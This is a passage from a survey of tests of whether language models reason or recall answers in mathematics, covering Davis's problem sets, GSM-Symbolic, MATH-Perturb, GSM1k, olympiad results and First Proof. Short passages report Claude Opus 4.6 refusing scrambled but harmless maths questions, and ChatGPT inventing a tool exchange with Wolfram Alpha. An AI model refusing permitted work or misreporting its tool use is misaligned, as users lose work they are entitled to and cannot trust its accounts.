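In September 2024 Davis gave all three sets to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which could not yet run code or search the web. It scored 24 out of 32 on the Arbitrary Numerical problems, 48 out of 53 on the Calculation-Free ones and 18 out of 20 on the Motivated Numerical ones. It more than doubled the score the older model had achieved with tools on the problems that needed the most calculation.

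The counts are slightly uncertain. Davis reports five errors among the Calculation-Free problems but lists six problem numbers. Davis also describes two errors in the Arbitrary Numerical problems that are missing from the list of wrong answers, a wrong sign in a pendulum calculation and a bank-account answer that was off by one. Counting both would make the score 22. The problems and answers had also been online for a year, though Davis doubted that this had affected the result much.

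The rise suggests that setting up the problem had been the main obstacle in 2023. A calculator would still have helped o1-preview on some problems. It dropped a factor of π² in one and got the size of an electric force wrong in another. A lookup would also have helped when it was asked to count lunar eclipses, because the dates it attributed to a NASA catalogue bore no relation to NASA's.

Its answers to the clockwise-cities problems are the most relevant to the question of reasoning or retrieval. It gave each city's longitude x and latitude y and applied the shoelace formula, which for a triangle is

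A = ½ [x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)].

The absolute value of A is the triangle's area, and A is positive if the vertices run counterclockwise and negative if they run clockwise. With western longitudes negative, Caracas is at (−66.9, 10.5), Amarillo at (−101.8, 35.2) and Quebec at (−71.2, 46.8). This gives A ≈ −580, so the order is clockwise, which is correct.

Davis ran only three of the twelve problems and assumed that the method would work for the others, so nine of the 48 points are extrapolated. Davis also wondered where o1-preview got this rather obscure procedure. The training data may have contained it in full, applied to cities, in which case the model retrieved it. Or the model may have combined the formula from geometry with map coordinates on its own. Davis thought it would probably be very hard to determine which happened, and the written solution looks the same in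 both cases.

A harder example could test the model's understanding of the method. The formula treats the Earth as a flat map cut along the 180° line, so it can fail for a route across the Pacific. Davis suggested San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth but did not run the question. With standard longitudes A is negative, which means clockwise, but on a map centred on the Pacific the route runs from right to left along the top and then down, which is counterclockwise. Applying the formula mechanically would therefore give the wrong answer. Adding 360 to San Francisco's longitude corrects for the cut and makes A positive. A correct answer would not show where the model got the formula, but it would show that the model could adjust it to a case where it fails.

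### Twenty problems in 2025

In *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (June 2025), Davis tested two later OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini-high, on problems that a talented mathematics student should find manageable. Seventeen were new and three came from the earlier sets. The o3 model scored between 68% and 78%, depending on partial credit, while o4-mini-high scored 65%, or about 83% with ChatGPT's web search on. Davis, who describes himself as a noted AI sceptic, concluded that the best version had largely mastered mathematics at this level.

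Progress on the three old problems was uneven. With both plug-ins, GPT-4 had failed the pendulum problem and a problem about a rotated cube, and in 2025 all three versions solved them. No version in any year solved the third problem, about a satellite that passes over both poles and takes 14 hours 40 minutes per orbit. At 1:00 pm the satellite is heading south, directly above a point at 40° N. The task is to find when it will next cross the plane that contains the 40° N circle of latitude.

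That plane lies 6,378 × sin 40° = 4,100 km north of the equator's plane. The satellite is 30,420 km from the Earth's centre, so it reaches the plane at latitude arcsin(4,100/30,420) = 7.7°. By then it has covered another 32.3° of its orbit, which takes 79 minutes, so it arrives at 2:19 pm. The models did not distinguish between being above 40° N and being in the plane of that circle. A calculator can compute the arcsine, but the model has to identify the triangle to solve. The solution had been public since 2023 and the 2025 models still missed it, so publication alone does not explain their success with the other two.

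A tool could do almost nothing to help with another problem. In the plane, region U lies between x = −5 and x = −4, and region V lies between x = 4 and x = 5. One line cuts both regions in half by area. A second line has a third of U's area and three quarters of V's below it. The task is to say where the two lines can cross. Compared with the first line, the second has less of U below it and more of V. If the lines crossed to the left or right of both regions, the second would have more of both regions below it or less of both, so they must cross between x = −5 and x = 5. All three versions answered that the lines could cross anywhere. Davis found this the most striking of the failures, since the answer is visually almost obvious.

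### One model with the tool on and off

The two runs of o4-mini-high come close to the comparison that the 2023 study lacked. With web search on, the model solved four problems that it had missed with search off, but missed one part of a problem that it had got right with search off. Lookup is a poor explanation for the improvement, because none of those four problems needed any fact from the web. The only output with signs of a search gave seven unhelpful references and a wrong answer. OpenAI had published almost nothing about what the search option did, and it may have changed more than access to the web. The difference may also be partly chance. Davis ran a rough significance test, which came out right at the usual 5% threshold, but did not trust it.

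The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. OpenAI reported, in an announcement quoted by Davis, that o3 with a Python interpreter solved 98.4% of the 2025 problems on the first attempt and all of them by majority vote over eight attempts. OpenAI warned against comparing such results with scores obtained without tools, because a computer makes the exam considerably easier.

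One typical contest problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. A contestant has to notice that the left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). There are 51 pairs with 4x = 3y and 67 with 3x = −2y, and (0, 0) belongs to both, so the answer is 117. A program can get the same answer by trying all 40,401 pairs, so the tool removes the need for the factorisation that the question was meant to test, as well as the arithmetic.

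Using a tool may make solutions worse when the reasoning itself matters. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compared solutions that models wrote with and without Code Interpreter, using GPT-5 to grade the errors. With the tool, the models made fewer arithmetic and algebra errors, but nearly all of them made more logical errors and unjustified assumptions, and fewer solutions were free of errors. A language model's grading is weaker evidence than an expert's, but we would expect this pattern if models use computed results in place of arguments. A program that finds 117 pairs by checking every case proves the count, but checking the first thousand cases of a claim about all whole numbers doesn't prove the claim for the rest.

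Training has improved some aspects of how models use tools and worsened others. According to *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026), recent work found that rewarding correct final answers improves both a model's interaction with a code interpreter and its mathematics. But *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that training models to reason made them hallucinate more about tools, even when the training used only mathematics problems and no tools. ChatGPT showed this kind of failure when it invented an exchange with Wolfram Alpha about Dutch pigs.

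Tests like Davis's are now too easy for the best models. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions with known answers. After each model in the first round had made one attempt, 41 questions remained unsolved. Twenty attempts by each of three models reduced this number to 16, two models with longer thinking time reduced it to 2, and newer models had reduced it to 1 by September 2026. Because the gains came from both better models and repeated attempts, they do not isolate the effect of tools. The results also show how much a single attempt per problem, the usual procedure in Davis's tests, can understate what a model can solve.

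### Errors that a tool hides or exposes

Tools repair slips in calculation and supply missing data, but the model still has to choose the right equations. When it chooses wrongly, the tool's precision can make the answer look better than it is. One of the 2023 problems asks for a circle on the Earth's surface through Cairo, Peking and Moscow. How much larger is the curved area inside it than the flat disc with the same edge? If θ is the angle at the Earth's centre between the middle of the curved area and its edge, the ratio is

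2π(1 − cos θ) / (π sin² θ) = 2 / (1 + cos θ).

The ratio can only lie between 1, for a tiny circle, and 2, for one that divides the Earth in half. For these cities it is 1.108. Wolfram Alpha returned 0.5782089440059505 to GPT-4, which reported 0.578. GPT-4's request had put distances in kilometres into a cosine that takes radians, so the tool treated 4,695 km as 4,695 radians, or 747 full turns. The formula was also wrong. The tool's sixteen digits make its result look carefully calculated, and someone who saw only the answer would have to know that the ratio cannot be less than 1 to notice the error.

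On one SciBench problem, GPT-4's answer was much further off with Python than without it. The problem asks how much energy a glowing body at 298 K, roughly room temperature, gives off in blue light compared with red. The correct ratio is 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Reasoning in words, GPT-4 wrote the right formula but made an arithmetic error and got 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶. With Python, it put one of the wavelengths in the wrong place in the formula, and the program returned 3.95 × 10³³. A grader who looks only at final answers marks both wrong, although the model had the physics right in the first.

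An absurd result can also reveal what the model has misunderstood, if something checks it. Another of Davis's problems asks how fast a single molecule of salt must move to have as much kinetic energy as a small piece of zinc travelling at 100 metres per second. The answer is just below the speed of light, and finding it requires the relativistic formula. With either plug-in, GPT-4 used the ordinary formula ½mv² and got a speed more than 87,000 times that of light. The version with Code Interpreter pointed out that this was physically impossible, but it suggested that the problem contained a mistake and asked the user to check the wording.

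## Tests that alter familiar problems

Writing new problems, as Davis and Aaronson did, takes time and provides no earlier score to compare with. Researchers can instead make small changes to a familiar problem that a model already solves. Changing the numbers, for instance, should make a model fail if it recalls the answer but not if it applies the method.

The table below gives four versions of a grade-school problem that asks how many kiwis Oliver has after picking some on each of three days. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used the version with the irrelevant clause.

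| Version | Friday | Saturday | Sunday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44 | 58 | Double Friday's number | 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 |
| New numbers | 31 | 47 | Double Friday's number | 31 + 47 + 62 = 140 |
| Irrelevant clause | 44 | 58 | Double Friday's number, but five are a bit smaller than average | 190 |
| Changed condition | 44 | 58 | A third of the total for all three days | 102 × 3/2 = 153 |

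With the changed condition, adding up the days in order no longer works, because Sunday's number depends on the total. Friday and Saturday together make up two thirds of it, so the total is 153.

A model that had stored only the answer 190 would still be correct when the irrelevant clause was added, but would fail when the numbers changed. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B doubled 44 correctly, then subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, so they can't have been recalling the answer to the original problem. Their error looks more like a habit learned from school problems, in which nearly every number is needed.

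### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 it was so widely used that contamination was a worry. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of its problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each and gave all 5,000 to 25 models, with eight worked examples before every question.

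They also made some problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. A longer version cuts the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The longest version also takes 25% off bills over $10, so the call costs $18. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

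| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were trying to reproduce steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The results with extra conditions support this only weakly, because such conditions make the problems harder for anyone, and o1-preview performed well on them.

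The losses from new names and numbers are also weaker evidence than they look, because 100 original problems are a small sample. A model that is right 85% of the time will typically score between 78 and 92 on 100 questions, just by chance. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts) tested each model's change separately. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Comparing sets of seven models together gave some weak evidence of a general decline.

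The new numbers were often larger too. One original problem has 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. The model's actual score had fallen from 88.0% to 82.1%, so arithmetic errors could explain much of the drop if other templates had the same fault. For Llama3-8B, the estimated effect was less than one percentage point.

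Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded in a later version of their paper that their results would not be significant under these statistical assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a problem should solve it regardless of the names in it. They acknowledged that people also make mistakes, but thought this very rare in simple arithmetic done on paper. Their argument is strongest for changes of name, which don't affect the arithmetic. Those changes did alter some of the models' answers, so the models' success depended partly on the wording.

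Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models, using a method that accounts for differences in difficulty between problems. The performance of eight models changed significantly on the new problems. These problems contained larger numbers, and after correcting for this, four models still showed a significant change.

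The eight models seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's drop in accuracy disappeared when it wrote Python code, which suggests that it had struggled with arithmetic. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the worked examples listed the known quantities under a heading, so it had probably lost track of what each number stood for. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than learned patterns for Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B. All the models they tested were small and are now old.

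### Does code protect against altered numbers?

If arithmetic errors cause the drop, a model that writes a program to do the calculations should lose less accuracy. *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (Kutakh, 2026) tested this with 1,000 pairs of original and altered GSM-Symbolic problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, attempted them in three ways: in words, with a single program as in program-aided language models, and with a program written and run one step at a time.

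| Method | Originals correct | Altered versions correct | Drop in points | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.3 | 18 | 5 |
| Single program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 1.7 | 31 | 14 |
| Program in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 1.4 | 25 | 11 |

A problem counts as newly wrong if Haiku solved the original but not the altered version. This happened to 1.8% of problems when Haiku reasoned in words and 3.1% when it wrote a single program. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Haiku can reliably do sums of this size, so using Python for them offered little benefit.

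One badly worded problem accounts for much of the gap. Allan buys 60 cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", but that number could mean the cannolis he bought, the ones he already had or the total. Both program methods failed on 9 of the problem's 11 altered versions, while the method using words failed on 2. That difference of 7 is more than half of the 13 extra problems that the single-program method got wrong.

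Another problem suggests that Haiku was not simply repeating published answers. Pat is filling a flower bed 111 feet long with plants 12 inches wide, leaving 1.5 feet between them. Pat already has 17 plants and can buy more at $6 each. All three methods consistently gave a cost of about $162, and Kutakh marked this answer wrong because the official answer is $342.

The official figure works only if each plant takes up 1.5 feet in total, since 111/1.5 = 74 plants and (74 − 17) × 6 = 342. But 1 foot of plant plus 1.5 feet of space makes 2.5 feet, which gives 44 plants and (44 − 17) × 6 = 162. Haiku's answer fits the wording better. Kutakh blamed the model for misunderstanding, but also suggested giving such problems to people to see whether the problems themselves were at fault.

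A model that relied on stored answers would probably lose more than 1.3 points, but GSM-Symbolic was public before Haiku's training ended, so some of the altered versions may have been in its training data. The small loss is also consistent with the model having learned a template well and only having to fill in new names and numbers.

### Irrelevant clauses

Accuracy fell far more on GSM-NoOp, the set of problems with irrelevant clauses, and Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop was significant for every model. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight solved versions of the same question without the clause. This should have made it obvious which numbers mattered, but the models from their main comparison hardly improved.

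Some of the errors are hard to excuse. In one problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. Prices were 10% lower last year, and the task is to find what he should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and gave last year's price, $261.90.

Other questions are less clear. Someone buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. How much more do the loaves cost than the muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins"? The intended answer is $60, because donating the items doesn't change what they cost. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. The word "if" makes the donation sound like a condition of the question, and some people might well read it that way.

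*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested how much such ambiguity matters. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for GSM-Symbolic problems, 945 of them usable. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of these to be truly irrelevant. Before this filtering, the new problems reproduced the drop Apple had reported. On the 117 approved problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

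The rerun used the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple's results came out, so better models are not the whole explanation. Unclear questions could have caused much of the original drop. But a language model may classify a clause as ambiguous when the clause tends to mislead language models, so the filter could have removed some of the hardest fair questions.

It also removed clauses that change the answer, such as one saying that three of a player's baskets later turned out to be worth two points instead of three. A model that acts on such a clause has read the problem correctly, so the drop measured without this filtering is weak evidence about reasoning. The kiwi problem doesn't have this flaw, because small kiwis still count as kiwis.

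### Changes that defeat the memorised method

A model can use a learned procedure to solve problems with new numbers or irrelevant clauses, because the original method still works. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also included changes that make the original method fail. It used 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems, and twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each. The simple version could be solved with the original method, while the hard version needed a different and more difficult one. Both versions had new answers but stayed as close as possible to the original wording.

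The researchers did not allow tools, because a short program that tries every possibility solves many of these problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 18 models.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
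| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, behaved much as we would expect if it relied on recall. MATH is divided into training and test problems, and the model solved 32% of the original training problems but only 5% of the original test problems. After simple changes to the problems, it solved about 7% and 8% respectively, so nearly all its advantage on the training problems had depended on their exact details. o1-mini solved about 93% of the training problems with or without simple changes, so its success did not depend on those details.

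Results on the hard changes are more difficult to interpret, because these changes make the problems harder as well as less familiar. Even a student who had never seen the originals would do worse on the changed versions. The errors are better evidence. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. There are 120 possible groups, ten of which occupy consecutive seats, so the probability that the three sit together is 10/120 = 1/12.

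In the hard version, the three give presentations in a fixed order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can present in either order, which makes 20 successful choices and a probability of 20/720 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the new condition with "all three sit together" and gave the old answer, 1/12. It got the problem right in 10 of 20 repeated attempts, so it could find the correct method, but not reliably.

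o1-mini made a similar mistake with an equation. The original asks for all whole numbers that satisfy it and the new version asks only for the smallest. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini found the right solutions, 10 and 13, and then gave both. Huang and colleagues read through 20 errors from each of these two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods or goals. That is eight errors and five, so the percentages are rough.

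The researchers also showed models the original problem and its solution before asking the altered one. This helped nearly all of them when the changes were simple. When the changes were hard, it corrected some answers but made others wrong, and most models gained less than five points overall. A solution to a similar problem can supply a useful idea, but it can also lead a model to overlook what has changed. The same could happen when the model recalls the solution from its weights.

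The original problems no longer distinguish the best models. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a results page for a selection of the unaltered problems, ranked Gemini 3 Pro first with 96.4% in January 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. A score that high does not show how a model would handle the round-table problem.

### Scrambled questions and corrupted working

A test can also disguise a problem's text without changing the mathematics. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 reversible changes to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. For example, they reversed the order of the words, mixed the letters of two problems together, or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. They told the model how to undo nearly all the changes. Someone with pen and paper could recover every problem exactly.

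GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled questions, possibly because its safety filters flagged them as attempts at manipulation. Open models lost up to 54%, and two of them scored zero when the letters of two problems alternated.

These failures have more to do with reading than with mathematics. Gemini got 99% of the 2024 problems right when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. This kind of scrambling breaks up the familiar tokens. The high scores may still reflect memory, because a model that has unscrambled the text has recovered the published problem and can recall the answer if training stored it.

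In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) kept GSM8K problems unchanged but corrupted the opening steps of their solutions, then had 13 models finish them. In one problem, Mona joins nine groups of four other players. She meets three players a second time, so she has played with 9 × 4 − 3 = 33 different people. The corrupted opening states that 9 × 4 = 15, and a model that uses that result will answer 12.

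In this test, recall would help a model, because it could give 33 whatever the opening steps contained. The smallest models lost 50–60% of their accuracy when a sum was wrong, which suggests that they were calculating from the written steps. Large models lost much less. Their scores alone don't show whether they noticed the mistake and redid the sum or recalled the answer, which is possible because GSM8K is public.

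Other changes lowered accuracy less. Unnecessary extra steps lowered it by no more than 6%, even in the smallest models. Missing steps, or a false result attributed to the problem's author, lowered small models' accuracy by about 10%. Changing units partway through, such as from minutes to seconds, still lowered medium-sized models' accuracy by more than 5%, although the working remained correct.

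### Longer versions of the same puzzle

*The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), by a group at Apple that included several of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be lengthened without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

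To move N discs, the solver moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the N − 1 discs back on top of it. If L(N) is the number of moves, then

L(N) = 2L(N − 1) + 1, with L(1) = 1, so L(N) = 2ᴺ − 1.

Ten discs therefore take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767. The number of moves grows more slowly in the other puzzles. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives (N + 1)² − 1 moves for a puzzle with jumping checkers, or 120 when N is 10. Rearranging N stacked blocks takes a number of moves roughly proportional to N.

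The Apple group compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On the shortest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. The reasoning models were ahead at medium lengths. Beyond a certain length, both kinds solved none. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles passed that length. The group concluded that reasoning models eventually run into the same fundamental limitations as ordinary ones.

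A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly as discs are added, even if it still uses the right method. Suppose it makes each move correctly with probability 0.999 and never corrects a mistake. The chance of a perfect solution is then 0.999 raised to the number of moves, which is 88% for seven discs, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. A person writing out thousands of moves by hand would also make mistakes.

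Some of the puzzles in the original test had no solution. In River Crossing, N people and their N agents must cross in a boat with k seats, and nobody may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a solution exists only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, so six pairs cannot cross in a boat for three. Some of the zero scores in River Crossing came from such impossible cases and don't measure the models' ability.

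*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which its human author says was written mostly by Claude Opus, raised the same problem and added another. The models had to list every move, and the list could exceed their output limit. At five tokens a move, the solution for 15 discs takes about 164,000 tokens. Ten discs need only about 5,000, so the limit explains failures on the longest puzzles much better than failures on shorter ones.

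*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested models on the Tower of Hanoi because it always has a solution. None of the models reached the 30,000-token limit, so the study concluded that lack of space was not the main cause of failure. This answers only part of the objection, because a model may still stop early or abbreviate its answer when the list of moves would be very long.

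The *Comment* also describes a small test in which models wrote a program to print the moves instead of listing them. Several models that could not reliably write out long solutions produced a correct program for 15 discs. In Python, such a program can be this short:

```
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print(start, "to", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)
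```

The program shows that the model can state the method even when it can't carry out thousands of steps without a mistake. But writing that program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the model may well have recalled it. The long list of moves is less likely to be stored in full, but a solver who knows the method needs only patience to write it out. Neither version of the test can show whether a model would have found the method itself.

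## Tests on problems whose solutions were not public

A model cannot recall a solution that nobody had published when its training ended. New problems are therefore a stricter test than altered ones, whose published originals the model may recall. Researchers can write new problems, take them from a contest as soon as it ends, or ask mathematicians for results they have proved but not published.

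Contamination is hard to prevent once a test's solutions are public. Much of the training data comes from the web, where people copy test questions and solutions into forums and teaching material. Developers commonly delete passages that share long runs of words with a known test, but this can miss reworded questions.

### A fresh copy of a grade-school test

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured how much contamination had inflated scores on GSM8K, the problem set on which GSM-Symbolic is based. Their company, Scale AI, commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, from people who worked without language models. In one, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 in total, so each share has to sell for $44.

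The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

The models with the largest drops scored 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, called GSM1k. By chance, a score of 80% on a set this size would vary by only about two points either way. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k, while the GPT, Gemini and Claude models lost little or nothing. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it was not simply recalling stored answers.

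To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would generate the text of GSM8K's test problems. For a text of c characters made up of tokens x₁, x₂, …, the measure is

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A high value suggests that the model has seen the text. Models with higher values tended to lose more on the new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract calls this figure r², which would mean a stronger link.)

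Some models did not fit the pattern. Llemma's training data contained a few GSM8K problems, yet the model did about as well on the new set as on GSM8K. Math-Shepherd did much worse on the new set, although GSM8K's text was relatively unfamiliar to it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can tune a model to a test without training it on the test's questions, for example by collecting similar practice problems or choosing whichever version of the model scores best.

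The strongest models may have shown no drop because their developers filtered the data better or because the models could solve such problems without having seen them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone, which favours the second explanation. But the models could still have been applying a learned procedure rather than deriving the solution, because grade-school problems need only standard methods, even when every sentence is new.

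### Olympiad problems, 2025 to 2026

Mathematics contests provide harder problems, and new ones every year. *MathArena* (2025) describes a project that tests models on contest problems soon after their release. By the time of the paper, the project had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

The United States of America Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) gives school students nine hours to write proofs for six problems. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 problems to 11 reasoning models within hours of the problems' release, and experts marked the proofs. Most models scored close to zero. Similar models were already doing very well on the AIME, where only the final number counts.

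The 2025 AIME was also new, so the lack of stored solutions cannot explain the difference by itself. A more likely reason is that developers had mostly trained reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. This training rewards a model for finding the right number, even if its argument has gaps that a marker would penalise.

Scores on proofs then rose quickly. In July 2025 a general-purpose OpenAI model earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). That score was enough for a gold medal and is equivalent to full marks on five of the six problems. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites a Google DeepMind post from the same month announcing that an advanced version of Gemini had officially reached gold-medal standard.

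MathArena tested newer models on the USAMO in March 2026. Enterprise DNA (2026), a training company, reports scores of 95.24% (40 of 42 points) for GPT-5.4, 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44.6% for the open model Step-3.5-Flash. Three language models marked the proofs this time, so the comparison with 2025 is inexact, but the change in marking could hardly explain a rise from near zero to 95%.

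In July 2026, AFP reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced full marks for their systems on that year's IMO problems. The contest had 666 human participants, and two members of the American team also earned perfect scores, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026).

A new olympiad problem still resembles many older ones. Contestants prepare by working through past papers, and language models in effect do the same, since the papers and their solutions are on the web. The problems must also be solvable with a fairly small set of techniques that a school student can learn. A model may therefore recall every technique it needs but still have to work out which ones to use and in what order.

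Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, try to remove this stored knowledge. In their example of how it helps, the task is to decide whether a set of points, some joined by lines, can be coloured with two colours so that every joined pair differs. A model that has stored the relevant theorem only has to check for a closed loop with an odd number of lines, since two colours are enough exactly when there is no such loop.

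Arkoudas and Batzoglou's test, ProofGrid, uses abstract logic, where the symbols have no meaning and there are few theorems to remember. A program checks the proofs. On one proof-writing task, o4-mini scored 6% and o3 scored 22%, although o4-mini had been slightly ahead on the 2025 AIME. They see this as a sign that contest scores depend partly on memorised knowledge. However, OpenAI had obtained those AIME scores with a Python interpreter, which weakens the contrast. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% on an easier ProofGrid task, so at least one model could write proofs with very little mathematical knowledge.

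### First Proof's trial round

First Proof is a project by research mathematicians that avoids the narrow range of contest problems. Its organisers collect lemmas (results proved on the way to a larger theorem) whose proofs have not yet been published. In February 2026 they posted ten lemmas whose proofs were at most five pages long and gave everyone a week to try them.

The Sociable, a technology news site, reports that publicly available models, including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, offered proofs for all ten problems in the organisers' own trials, but only two passed expert review. Unreleased models did better. OpenAI judged that at least five of its internal model's ten proofs were probably correct. It had also thought its proof for problem 2 was correct, but withdrew that claim after mathematicians examined it. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems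 test AI* that all the systems together solved at least six problems.

It was hard to tell how much of this work the models had done alone. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. The model was also still in training and solved more problems as training went on. The organisers did not mark the proofs formally, and some were nearly impossible to check.

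### The second batch

For the next round, in June 2026, the organisers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten problems from fields ranging from computability to probability, with human proofs of at most eight pages. To prevent leaks, contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system except through a service that kept no data.

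They used that service to try the problems on several models, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. No model solved any of the ten problems the organisers finally chose. The organisers dropped two other candidate problems, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result and the other because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The scores below may therefore understate how well the systems would do on ordinary lemmas.

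One of the four entrants was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times, check their work and send it back for improvement. Each system had 24 hours and received no human help. Thirty experts marked the proofs without knowing which system had written them. In the table, a proof counts as accepted if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

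| System | Main model | Accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 10 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

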